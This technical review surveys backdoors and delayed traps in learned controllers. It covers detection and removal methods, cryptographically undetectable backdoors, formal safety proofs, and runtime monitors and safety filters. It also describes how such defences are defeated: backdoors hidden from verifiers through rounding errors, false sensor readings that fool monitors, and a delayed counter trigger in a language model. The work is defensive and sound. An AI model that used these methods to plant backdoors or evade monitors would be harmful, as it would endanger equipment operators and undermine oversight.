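TrojAI left out backdoors that change a network's structure, on the grounds that a buyer can find them by checking the structure on delivery. Such a check would expose the second network that Younesi and colleagues added to a robot's controller, and the counter that Ding and colleagues added to a language model. The check is worth making because the counter creates the longest delay of any backdoor described so far. It works only if the buyer knows what structure to expect and receives the model in a form that allows inspection.

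### Methods designed for learned agents

In 2023, Junfeng Guo and colleagues published PolicyCleanse, a detection method specifically for reinforcement learning. It addresses backdoors that respond to an opponent's moves, like those in *BACKDOORL*. The method searches for moves after which the victim's total reward drops sharply, allowing for a delay of several steps. The researchers then retrain the victim to ignore those moves.

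BIRD, which Xuan Chen and colleagues also published in 2023, reconstructs a possible trigger from a finished policy and an untampered environment, without information about the attack. If the evidence suggests a backdoor, the researchers retrain the policy to remove it. They tested BIRD on three attacks in ten environments and found it effective. BIRD needs an environment the inspector can trust, which might be difficult to obtain if the backdoor came from the simulator, as in the Daze attack.

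In 2022, Shubham Bharti and colleagues took a different approach that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. They record observations from a clean environment and work out which combinations of readings normally occur together. These combinations form a *subspace* of all possible observations. A filter removes any part of a new observation that lies outside this subspace before the policy receives it. For example, if the readings from two level sensors always rise and fall together, the filter would remove a signal in which only one of them changes.

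Bharti and colleagues proved that the filtered policy performs within ε of the best possible return, even when the trigger is present, if the number of clean observations is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation and γ is the discount factor. (Here ε is a loss of return, not a perturbation budget.) The requirement grows quickly for controllers that plan far ahead. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by 625. The proof also depends on the trigger lying outside the normal subspace. The cross of lava squares in TrojAI consisted entirely of things the agent could normally see, so a filter of this kind might let it through.

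### Can retraining remove a backdoor?

Retraining, or *fine-tuning*, on clean data can weaken a backdoor without anyone knowing its trigger. Inspectors may also delete parts of the network that seem to serve no normal purpose. Both methods risk damaging ordinary performance. TrojAI therefore scored removal methods by multiplying two fractions:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

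If a method removes 90% of an attack's success and keeps 95% of normal accuracy, its fidelity is 0.855.

In a test on networks that recognise street signs, deleting weights left the triggers working 24% of the time and reduced accuracy on normal images to 71%. Correcting activations while the network was running left the triggers working 7% of the time and kept accuracy at 96%. However, the researchers had trained the correction method on other backdoored sign-recognition networks, which an operator might not have.

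Even 7% may be too high for safety-critical equipment. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A weakened backdoor can also be harder to detect. Four TrojAI detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst were about the same as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, the reliability of the trigger made little difference to detection.

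Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed. If an operator finds one, training a new policy with trusted data and a trusted simulator would be safer than repairing the old policy.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories.

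Their general method uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier works as follows:

1. It treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is not valid for that message, it gives the normal answer.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the attacker's answer.

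Without the key, a tester who can run the classifier but cannot look inside it could find an input that activates the backdoor only by forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test has more than a negligible chance of doing this. The result assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse.

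Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. These constructions apply to particular training methods that begin with random features, and they rely on stronger assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are to solve, including one related to lattices.

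The theorem is consistent with the TrojAI results, because the programme's evaluators planted backdoors by ordinary means, mostly by altering training data or rewards. Reese and colleagues list cryptographic backdoors as a subject for future research. High detection rates in TrojAI are therefore only weak evidence that inspection would find a backdoor designed to defeat it.

The theorem also does not show that every small controller could contain an undetectable backdoor. The attacker must fit a digital signature into the controller's input, and a common type is 512 bits long. The water rig's controller receives 24 readings, so an attacker who could freely set the last four bits of each would have only 96 bits. A camera image of 84 by 84 pixels has room for 7,056 bits at one bit per pixel. The attacker would also need exact control of the digital signal, because a patch on the floor or a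 false sign could not reliably deliver the right bits through a noisy sensor.

The signature check also takes up space in the controller, so it would be hard to fit into a network with about 6,000 parameters, and someone who could inspect the program would have a good chance of noticing it. No one has extended the constructions that stay hidden under full inspection to the standard methods for training controllers. For small controllers with few inputs, the theorem mainly rules out a universal detector. It is a more serious concern for large policies that use cameras and come from an untrusted supplier.

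### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Common failures and their frequency | Rare triggers and conditions an attacker would choose | About three million trials to show a rate below one in a million |
| Directed search | Weaknesses that bring equipment gradually closer to failure | Triggers with no effect until they are exactly right | An accurate simulator and many long runs |
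| Trained adversary | Sequences of actions that exploit a policy | Weaknesses that a different adversary would find | Repeated training, with new adversaries after each repair |
| Weight analysis | Backdoors similar to known examples | New types of backdoor, and weaknesses in clean policies | A collection of clean and backdoored policies |
| Trigger inversion | Small, consistent triggers | Complex, multiple or cryptographic triggers | Access to the weights and heavy computing for each policy |
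| Filtering to a trusted subspace | Triggers outside normal combinations of readings | Triggers made of normal readings | Clean data from normal operation |

An operator could reasonably start by checking the delivered model's structure, which takes little time, and then spend most of the testing budget on directed search. Directed search can find some backdoors, and it can also find weaknesses in a clean policy, so it is useful for ordinary safety even if nobody attacks. Weight analysis and trigger inversion make most sense when the policy, simulator or training data came from outside the organization.

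All this work applies to one version of the policy. After retraining, Lee and colleagues' side-by-side method would let testers focus on situations where the new version fails and the old one did not. Repeat testing would then take less effort, but it would miss any weakness that both versions share.

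## Can mathematical proof rule traps out?

A proof can rule out traps in small simulated systems, however long the harm is delayed. Unlike a test, it covers every situation within stated limits. But it applies to a mathematical model of the equipment, and that model may be wrong. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as systems grow.

### What the proof has to show

Suppose a controller reads the full state x of its equipment, and an attacker adds an alteration δ to each reading. The closed loop is then

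xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ + δₜ))

where f is a model that gives the next state from the present state and the command. To rule out traps, engineers have to prove this:

for every x₀ in S₀ and every series of alterations with |δₜ| ≤ ε, the state xₜ is never in F

S₀ is the set of allowed starting states, and F is the set of harmful states. A series of alterations can consist of one false reading followed by unaltered readings, so the statement covers time-bomb attacks with any delay.

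Researchers have also proved two weaker guarantees, neither of which rules out a trap. An *action guarantee* is a proof that no alteration within the budget changes the controller's action at a particular observation. That action may still be harmful, since a backdoored policy can consistently steer towards an obstacle. The guarantee may also not cover the controller's memory, in which case a false reading can leave the present command unchanged but alter a stored value that determines a command ten minutes later.

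A *reward guarantee* shows that the total reward stays above some bound during an attack. Discounting makes this a poor substitute for a safety guarantee. With γ at 0.95, the water rig earns a return of 60 for holding its target level, and it would still earn 59 if it received no reward from step 80 onwards. A flood less than three minutes into the run could therefore reduce the return by less than 2%. In the PNAct experiment described earlier, activating the backdoor even raised the reward.

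Much of the early work on certified reinforcement learning concerned these two guarantees. CROP, which Fan Wu and colleagues published in 2022, provided both for game-playing agents. Policy smoothing, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues published the same year, adds random noise to every observation so that a small deliberate alteration makes little difference. If the score passes a threshold with probability p under noise alone, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

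Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, B is the total size of the attacker's alterations over the whole game, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 99% and B equals σ, the guaranteed probability is 91%. Engineers could turn this into a safety guarantee for a run of fixed length by replacing the score with "no crash occurred". But a 91% guarantee would still allow a crash rate of up to 9%, which is far too high for most equipment.

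### Following every possible path

*Reachability analysis* addresses safety directly by calculating where the equipment could go. Because the exact set of possible states is usually too complicated to calculate, engineers use an *enclosure*, a simpler shape that contains the whole set:

1. Draw a box around all the allowed starting states.
2. Calculate limits on the commands that the controller could give for any state in the box and any alteration within the budget.
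3. Use the model to calculate a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps the harmful set. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2 with the new box.

If none of the boxes from 50 rounds overlaps the harmful set, the equipment is safe for 50 steps. An overlap alone does not prove that the equipment can reach a harmful state, because the box also contains states that the equipment can never reach.

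Step 2 requires limits on a neural network's output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how a leading tool calculates them in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The tool bounds each unit's output between two straight lines, one never above the true output and the other never below it. For inputs from −1 to 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3, so at an input of 0 it gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes this error because the unit's response is a straight line on each side. The tool can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor.

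Small errors of this kind accumulate over time. Suppose the model is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.2uₜ and the controller sets the command u equal to x. Each step then shrinks x to 0.8 of its size. A crude analysis might calculate the limits on x and u separately and lose track of the fact that they are equal. If both lie between −0.01 and 0.01, it has to allow for the highest x together with the lowest u:

0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.012

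The enclosure has grown by a factor of 1.2 while the true value has shrunk. After 50 steps the analysis allows for a value of

0.01 × 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 91

although the true value is below 0.0000002. If x were an error in a tank level, measured in percentage points, the analysis could not exclude a flood in a perfectly stable tank. This is the *horizon problem*: the longer the delay an analysis has to cover, the less precise its answer becomes.

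Better tools track relations between variables, which slows the enclosure's growth but does not always stop it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft docking for which a tool called CORA had to cover 40 one-second steps. Individual simulations looked stable, but the enclosure grew until it was useless. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes can help, though the number of boxes rises quickly. Another tool needed 1,024 boxes to cover five seconds of a simulated flight by a four-rotor drone.

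### One check for every delay

An *invariant* avoids the horizon problem. It is a set of states that the equipment cannot leave once it is inside. Engineers describe the set with a *barrier function* h, which is zero or positive at every state in the set and negative at every harmful state. They then check one condition:

h(f(x, π(x + δ))) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

The condition must hold for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every alteration δ of size up to ε. The constant α, above 0 and at most 1, limits how quickly the equipment can approach the edge of the set. If α is 0.1, h can fall by at most 10% per step.

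The condition covers only one step, but a short induction extends it to all of them. The equipment starts inside the set, so h(x₀) ≥ 0. If h(xₜ) ≥ 0 at some step t, then

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(xₜ) ≥ 0

so the state is still inside the set at the next step, and therefore at every later one. The attacker may choose a different δ each time, or wait a million steps before using one. The proof doesn't follow any path, so enclosure errors have no chance to accumulate. It also shows that the set contains no unrecoverable states, without anyone having to calculate where those states begin.

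The car with the wrong speed limit shows how this works. Let h be the car's sensor range minus its stopping distance:

h = 50 − v²/10

Here, harm means driving too fast to stop within sensor range, and h is positive up to 22.4 m/s. Suppose the stored limit is 24 m/s and the car is travelling at 22.3 m/s, where h is about 0.3. The controller speeds up to 22.5 m/s, and h falls to −0.6. The check therefore exposes the trap in one step, without an obstacle or a long simulation. This works only if engineers treat the stored limit as part of the state and allow it to be 24 m/s. The same applies to past readings and a recurrent network's internal values.

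Finding a suitable h is the hard part. A failed check doesn't prove that a trap exists, because another h might pass. Engineers can also enforce a barrier condition while the equipment runs by overriding commands that would violate the condition.

### Proving that the equipment recovers

A *Lyapunov function* V can prove both that the equipment stays in a safe set and that it returns to its target. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest, and it must shrink at every step:

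V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

where κ is between 0 and 1. Any Lyapunov function also provides a barrier. If ρ is the highest value of V that engineers will accept, they can set h = ρ − V. Then

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ ρ − (1 − κ)V(xₜ) = κρ + (1 − κ)h(xₜ) ≥ (1 − κ)h(xₜ)

which is the barrier condition with α equal to κ, for the case without interference.

To account for an attacker, engineers assume that each disturbance can raise V by at most d. The tutorial by Li and colleagues proves that V then stays below ρ as long as d/κ ≤ ρ. For example, if V shrinks by 10% a step and each disturbance adds at most 0.5, V can never rise above 5 from a lower starting value, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5. This holds even if the attacker interferes at every step. But requiring V to decrease under every permitted disturbance makes both training and verification much more demanding, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov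 Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026).

A related proof shows that the effect of interference fades. In a *contracting* system, the distance between any two paths shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step. Young and Pugeault measured this effect on individual simulated paths, whereas a contraction proof establishes it for every path in a region. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes how to train a controller and its proof together. The method cannot work across a branch point, such as the delivery robot's pillar.

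### What researchers have verified

The annual ARCH competition gives the clearest picture of what reachability tools can do with neural-network controllers. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 simulated problems, the same ones as in 2025. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results that Sasaki and colleagues report:

| Simulated system | Numbers in the state | Period covered | Successful proofs |
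|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50 steps) | Four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50 steps) | Two tools, 33 s and 58 min |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s (30 steps) | Two tools, 135 s and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30 steps) | Four tools, 2.3 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40 steps) | None for the full starting set |
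| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500 steps) | One tool, 227 s, for a smaller starting set |

The cart problem is hard to verify because of its long horizon. CORA succeeded only after the researchers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original set. The docking problem has far fewer steps but is also difficult. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

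The tools also found real failures. One problem tests a neural-network version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system from four initial rates of descent. If the pilot responded to each instruction with a mid-range acceleration, the system was safe at two of the four rates. With the worst permitted response, it was safe at only one.

The controllers in these problems receive true observations, and most of the uncertainty is about where the equipment starts. The results therefore do not cover an attacker who alters sensor readings, and allowing for one would make every enclosure larger. Only the docking and navigation controllers are described as trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others learned by imitating an existing controller.

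Proofs without a time limit have covered smaller systems. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, trained neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions:

| Simulated system | Numbers in the state | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other simple systems | 2 | Proof that the system returns close to its target | 3 to 4 s |
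| Pole on a cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the state stays within a set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | – |

For the last system, the researchers simulated more than a million flights, all of which reached the target. Yet a directed search could often find states where the Lyapunov condition failed. These states rule out a proof with that function, though they don't show that the drone would crash.

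More recent work has made small proofs faster and extended the regions they cover. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (November 2026) trained and verified controllers with 177 adjustable numbers for a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path. Each system's state again consisted of two numbers. With their most successful design, training and verification took about four minutes for the pendulum and under three for the vehicle. As is common, the proof left out a small region around the target, where the required decrease is too small to check reliably.

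Network size is not the main obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers. But those tests concern a single pass through the network, often with only a few altered pixels. One of the competition's control problems, which requires a safety proof of the kind described here, uses networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 adjustable numbers and two to six inputs. The small network imagined earlier for the water rig has 24 inputs, twice the largest number in the ARCH problems.

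### What robustness costs

A controller that has to be safe under every permitted alteration must be more cautious. For example, if the car's speed reading may be wrong by 1 m/s, the controller has to keep the reading below 21.4 m/s instead of 22.4 m/s. This loss is unavoidable because the controller cannot distinguish false readings from accurate ones.

Losses have been much larger in experiments. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could produce, then tested the resulting policies with six attacks on the policies' observations.

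| Simulated task | Normal return, ordinary training | Normal return, robust training | Return under the worst attack, ordinary training | Return under the worst attack, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Robust training cut normal returns by 32% to 72% but prevented the near-total failures. These results come from tests of six attacks, not from a proof, so an untested attack might do more damage.

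Part of the loss in normal performance appears to come from the training method. In theory, the best policy for normal conditions can also be the best under attack, if no permitted alteration would change which action is best. Li and colleagues found that a very strong attacker makes training more likely to get stuck on a mediocre policy. When they varied the attacker's strength during training, they got better returns both with and without attacks.

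Robust training can also make a controller easier to verify. In the ARCH navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states. An operator who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training starts.

### What a proof can miss

The most basic risk is that the model f is wrong. A payload or wind can change how an aircraft responds enough to compromise a barrier-based guarantee (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, *Neural Barriers*, 2026). Their method learns the change during flight and becomes more cautious when its estimate is uncertain, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the learning environment among the open problems for reinforcement learning.

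A small modelling choice can reverse the result. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement, assuming that it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool assumed continuous updates and found a violation. Both results can be correct under their own assumptions, but only one assumption matches the real controller. This dependence on the model is also a security problem, because if engineers derive f from the same doctored simulator that trained the policy, their safety proof may not apply to the real equipment.

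Cameras present a different difficulty because nobody can write a formula that covers every image that might show a pedestrian. Engineers can prove that small pixel changes to one photograph do no harm, but the proof hardly applies to other photographs. One VNN-COMP problem partly avoids this difficulty for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. It adds a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check ranges of four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The result covers only images the second network can generate, which probably don't include any showing a patch an attacker has glued to the taxiway.

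The proof also assumes a perturbation budget, ε, which an attacker who controls a sensor can exceed. For an important sensor, engineers could set ε to the sensor's full range, so that the proof covers any false value. Many controllers would fail this check, but some can pass, such as the traffic-signal controller described earlier, which could not choose an unsafe combination of green lights.

A proof also rules out only the harms that someone has included in F. If F contains floods but not worn-out valves, a policy that moves a valve thousands of unnecessary times a day can still pass verification.

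Finally, the installed software must match what the engineers verified. Retraining the policy invalidates the proof, and converting the policy to run on a different chip may do so too. Even an exact copy can behave slightly differently from what the proof predicts, because verifiers generally assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to check answers in VNN-COMP, since a result very close to a limit can change with the details of the calculation. Engineers can leave a margin for rounding, and they can use a digital fingerprint of the verified file to detect a later substitution.

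### When a proof covers a backdoor

A safety proof applies whether a flaw was planted or accidental. If the trigger is a combination of readings inside the verified set, the one-step check covers it. A backdoor that responds by driving the equipment out of the safe set violates the barrier condition, so a correct verifier cannot certify the policy. The verifier may also report the trigger as a counterexample.

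This also applies to the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. A verifier would probably run out of time before finding the trigger, but it could not prove the backdoored policy safe. An operator who accepted only proven policies would therefore reject it, along with many harmless policies too complicated to verify.

Delaying the harm gives the attacker no advantage against a proof. A counter like the one Ding and colleagues added to a language model is another number in the state, and a one-step check can cover all its values at once. But the engineers have to know that the counter exists and include it in the model they check.

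The proof doesn't cover triggers outside the verified set. A cross of five vases is outside that set if the model contains no vases, and so is a floor patch if the model represents the camera only as a distance measurement. Protecting against flaws caused by altered records requires a guarantee about the data, such as *BADControl*'s robust calculation of gains, which covers tampering up to a chosen size.

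An attacker may also target the verifier. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor that a leading verifier missed. Very small changes to the network's weights defeated that attack, but engineers would then have to verify the altered network and install that version.

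## Can a second system prevent the harm once a trap is set?

A second, simpler system can often prevent the harm if it acts before the equipment reaches an unrecoverable state. A trap that takes minutes to do damage gives the second system time to correct the course, unlike a false reading that causes an instant crash. It doesn't have to identify the attack, but it needs accurate information about the equipment, and several of its weaknesses come from that need.

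### Capping the car's speed

In the earlier braking example, a false speed limit left a car unable to stop within its 50 m sensor range. A monitor that caps the speed at √(2 × 5 × 50) ≈ 22.4 m/s removes this trap. The monitor uses only the car's speed, braking power and sensor range, so the false limit does not affect it. It would work equally well if mud on a sign had caused the error. The stored limit stays false and the car may still be speeding, but it can stop for a stationary obstacle.

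The speed cap depends on the assumed reaction time and braking rate. Allowing half a second of reaction time lowers it to 20 m/s. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5, the cap falls to 17.3 m/s even with no reaction time, so a monitor fixed at 22.4 m/s would permit a crash.

### Handing control to a trusted fallback

Runtime assurance is the general name for a simpler, trusted system that watches a complex controller and takes over when safety is threatened. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers, and update existing ones, on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

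- The complex controller runs the equipment in ordinary conditions.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse, and brings the equipment to a safe condition.
- The decision module switches to the fallback when the complex controller's commands could become unsafe. It can switch back once the equipment is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

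The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Waiting until the equipment breaks a limit is usually too late. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a way to check this by simulating the fallback for the next T seconds and calculating a margin:

M(x) = min { lowest h(x_θ) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T, h_b(x_T) }

Here x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds of the fallback, and h is zero or positive while the equipment is within its limits. The second term, h_b, is zero or positive if the manoeuvre ends in a state where the fallback can keep the equipment safe indefinitely. As long as M is not negative, the fallback can still keep the equipment safe.

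The module must also allow for the time between checks. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² and the module checks ten times a second, the car may gain 0.2 m/s before the next check. The module therefore has to act at about 22.2 m/s.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Synergistic Simplex* that a design of this kind always chooses a safe action if three assumptions hold: the check never approves an unsafe action, the fallback always has a safe action that leads to another manageable state, and the equipment stays within the conditions the engineers analysed. The proof no longer applies if an attacker can break any of these assumptions.

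If the learned controller takes over again with a false value still in its memory, it will head for the same limit again. Engineers could clear the memory and recheck stored settings before switching back.

### Correcting one command at a time

A *safety filter* leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only the commands that would be unsafe. Many filters use the barrier condition from the previous section. At each step, the filter finds the command u closest to the controller's own command u_c that satisfies the condition:

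minimise |u − u_c|² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x)

Suppose the car is travelling at 22 m/s, so h = 50 − 22²/10 = 1.6. With α at 0.1, h can fall no lower than 1.44 at the next step, so the speed can be at most 22.04 m/s. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the filter reduces it to about 0.36 m/s².

A *shield* does a similar job for a controller that chooses from a list of separate actions. It removes or replaces the unsafe ones.

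Filters are less disruptive than a complete switch. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that filters can cause chattering, in which commands change rapidly back and forth. A Simplex design restricts the learned controller to the region from which engineers have shown that the fallback can recover. If that region is much smaller than the region that is actually safe, the fallback will often take over unnecessarily.

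An ordinary barrier filter also does nothing until the current command violates its safety condition, even if a small correction now would avoid a large one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections, so the filter can act earlier. The original safety condition still applies in full, so an error in the estimate should reduce the filter's efficiency but not its safety.

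### Tests on aircraft, cars and robots

The most demanding flight test took place in September 2024 on the X-62, the modified F-16 that learned agents had flown earlier. Singletary and colleagues' system supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. It mixed the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn:

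command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ rises smoothly from about 0 to 1 as the margin M shrinks to zero. The system completed all 14 test points over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits but briefly exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model's.

The pilot's hostile commands reasonably approximate those of a backdoored policy, although the pilot did not falsify any sensor readings. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used runtime assurance with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62.

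Filters have also prevented failures by learned controllers in ground vehicles. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests of a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. Without the filter, the policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions, depending on the scenario, and with it there were none. Jäger and colleagues found that their Simplex design kept mobile robots safe when faults were introduced and when it supervised a controller trained by imitation learning.

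*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a learned policy on a small task, balancing a pole on a cart. The policy broke its safety limits in 23% of steps. Penalising violations during training reduced this only to 21.8% and lowered the average return from 88.5 to 54.4. A filter that checked the policy's commands during use prevented all violations, with an average return of 88.6.

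Unnecessary interventions are harder to measure. The *intervention rate* in the Koopman study is the share of steps on which the filter changes the command, so it also counts necessary changes. On the X-62, the system began to act fairly far from the altitude floor, and some tests involved rapid losses of speed. Bansal and colleagues say that an earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, can substantially reduce performance even when the learned software has no fault. Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. Their newer design first lets the learned software propose a safe alternative.

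### Detecting the attack instead

Runtime assurance checks how close the equipment is to danger. *Physics-based attack detection* looks for readings that contradict each other or the laws of physics. It compares each measurement y with the value ŷ that a model predicts, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large:

residual = y − ŷ

On the water rig, for example, the change in a tank's level should match inflow minus outflow. A sudden rise without enough inflow suggests a false reading or a fault.

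Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, had a language model write checks of this kind for a benchmark based on a water distribution network. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, tested its ideas on normal data, and the finished detector then ran without it. On seven new attacks, the detector raised an alarm during 87.4% of the attack time, compared with 34.9% for the best conventional method. False alarms made up about 11.5% of its alarm time.

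The detector did worst on the attack most like a false observation. The attacker changed a tank-level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to operators stayed in its normal range. The alarm was on for only 19% of that attack, and no other method did much better. A detector should therefore receive the same readings as the controller, plus independent readings to compare them with.

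*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit on a physical water-treatment testbed in which automatically derived physical rules caught only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Some of the missed attacks affected parts of the process that had no sensors, or made changes no larger than normal noise. An attacker can make some disturbances statistically hard to detect, so the lack of an alarm does not prove that the readings are true.

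After the single false reading in a time-bomb attack, a physics-based alarm may have nothing to detect, because all the later readings can be true and the equipment behaves as physics predicts until it fails. The car's false speed limit would not have triggered such an alarm either, because a sign can show any number.

Early warnings can count as false alarms in tests, even though operators need a warning before delayed harm occurs. In *SRLR* (2025), a detector for industrial controllers raised an alarm as soon as an attack started a pump, before the pipe burst. The test data labelled that period as normal, so the alarm counted as false.

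Detection also has to lead to a response. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives the example of a drone that descends because it receives false satellite signals. Its software detects that the reported altitude does not fit the commands it has sent, replaces the reading with a prediction from a physical model, and returns the drone to its original position. Such predictions become less reliable over time. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that methods that rely on them did worse during long attacks and during attacks on several sensors. A single false reading should be much easier to replace, if the detector flags it.

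### Anderson's alarm and limp-home mode

Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the time-bomb paper, suggested two defences that work in opposite ways. His chapter *New Directions?* (2020), in the textbook *Security Engineering*, first describes making a vision system less sensitive, so that it is harder to fool, and adding radar and ultrasonic sensors, so that the car depends less on vision. At least one vision system used in cars takes this approach.

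The other suggestion is to make one learned component so fragile that an attack sets off an alarm. The vehicle then enters a restricted "limp-home" mode, or stops and waits for a human driver. Anderson and colleagues experimented with networks trained to avoid certain outputs and internal activations. If one of these "taboo" values appears, the system flags a possible attack.

A fragile component could help against a time-bomb attack because it might react to the altered observation before the harm develops. It would not help against a fake road sign that looks real, because the sign would produce normal activations. An attacker could also set off the alarm to stop vehicles, so the restricted mode has to be safe in traffic.

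Waiting for a person is safe only after the vehicle has stopped or slowed down. Anderson notes that even an airline crew takes about eight seconds to regain proper control after an autopilot failure. In that time, a car at 24 m/s travels 192 m, almost four times the sensor range in the braking example.

### When the monitor receives the same false reading

A monitor can fail together with the controller if they share a sensor. A false road sign doesn't affect the 22.4 m/s speed cap, but a speedometer that reads 2 m/s too low would let the car reach 24.4 m/s.

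Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, used an ordinary barrier filter meant to keep a real drone inside a square. They tested four kinds of false position data, and three of them took the drone outside the square even though the filter was running.

They then added a method for comparing sensors. The drone had eight position and velocity readings, and the new filter allowed for any one of them being false. For each reading, it worked out which states were consistent with the other seven. It then chose a command that was safe in all the states it had found. The drone stayed safe or returned to the square in all four tests.

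Two things limit how widely the result applies. In the hardware tests, the researchers used two copies of the same signal as the two sets of readings and altered one copy, but real sensors disagree slightly even without an attack. The guarantee also requires a command that is safe in every possible state, and sometimes none exists. In that case, the researchers had the drone stop moving, which works for a hovering drone but not for a plane.

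If an attacker controls more sensors, the comparison may leave several very different possibilities. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate all of them for simple systems. The filter then has to be cautious. If one speedometer reads 20 m/s and another reads 24 m/s, and the monitor can't tell which is false, it should assume 24 m/s.

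Different kinds of sensor are better than several copies of one kind, because the same trick is less likely to fool them all. The nuclear industry applies a similar principle to software. According to *GURU* (2026), the industry's main concern about shared failures in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

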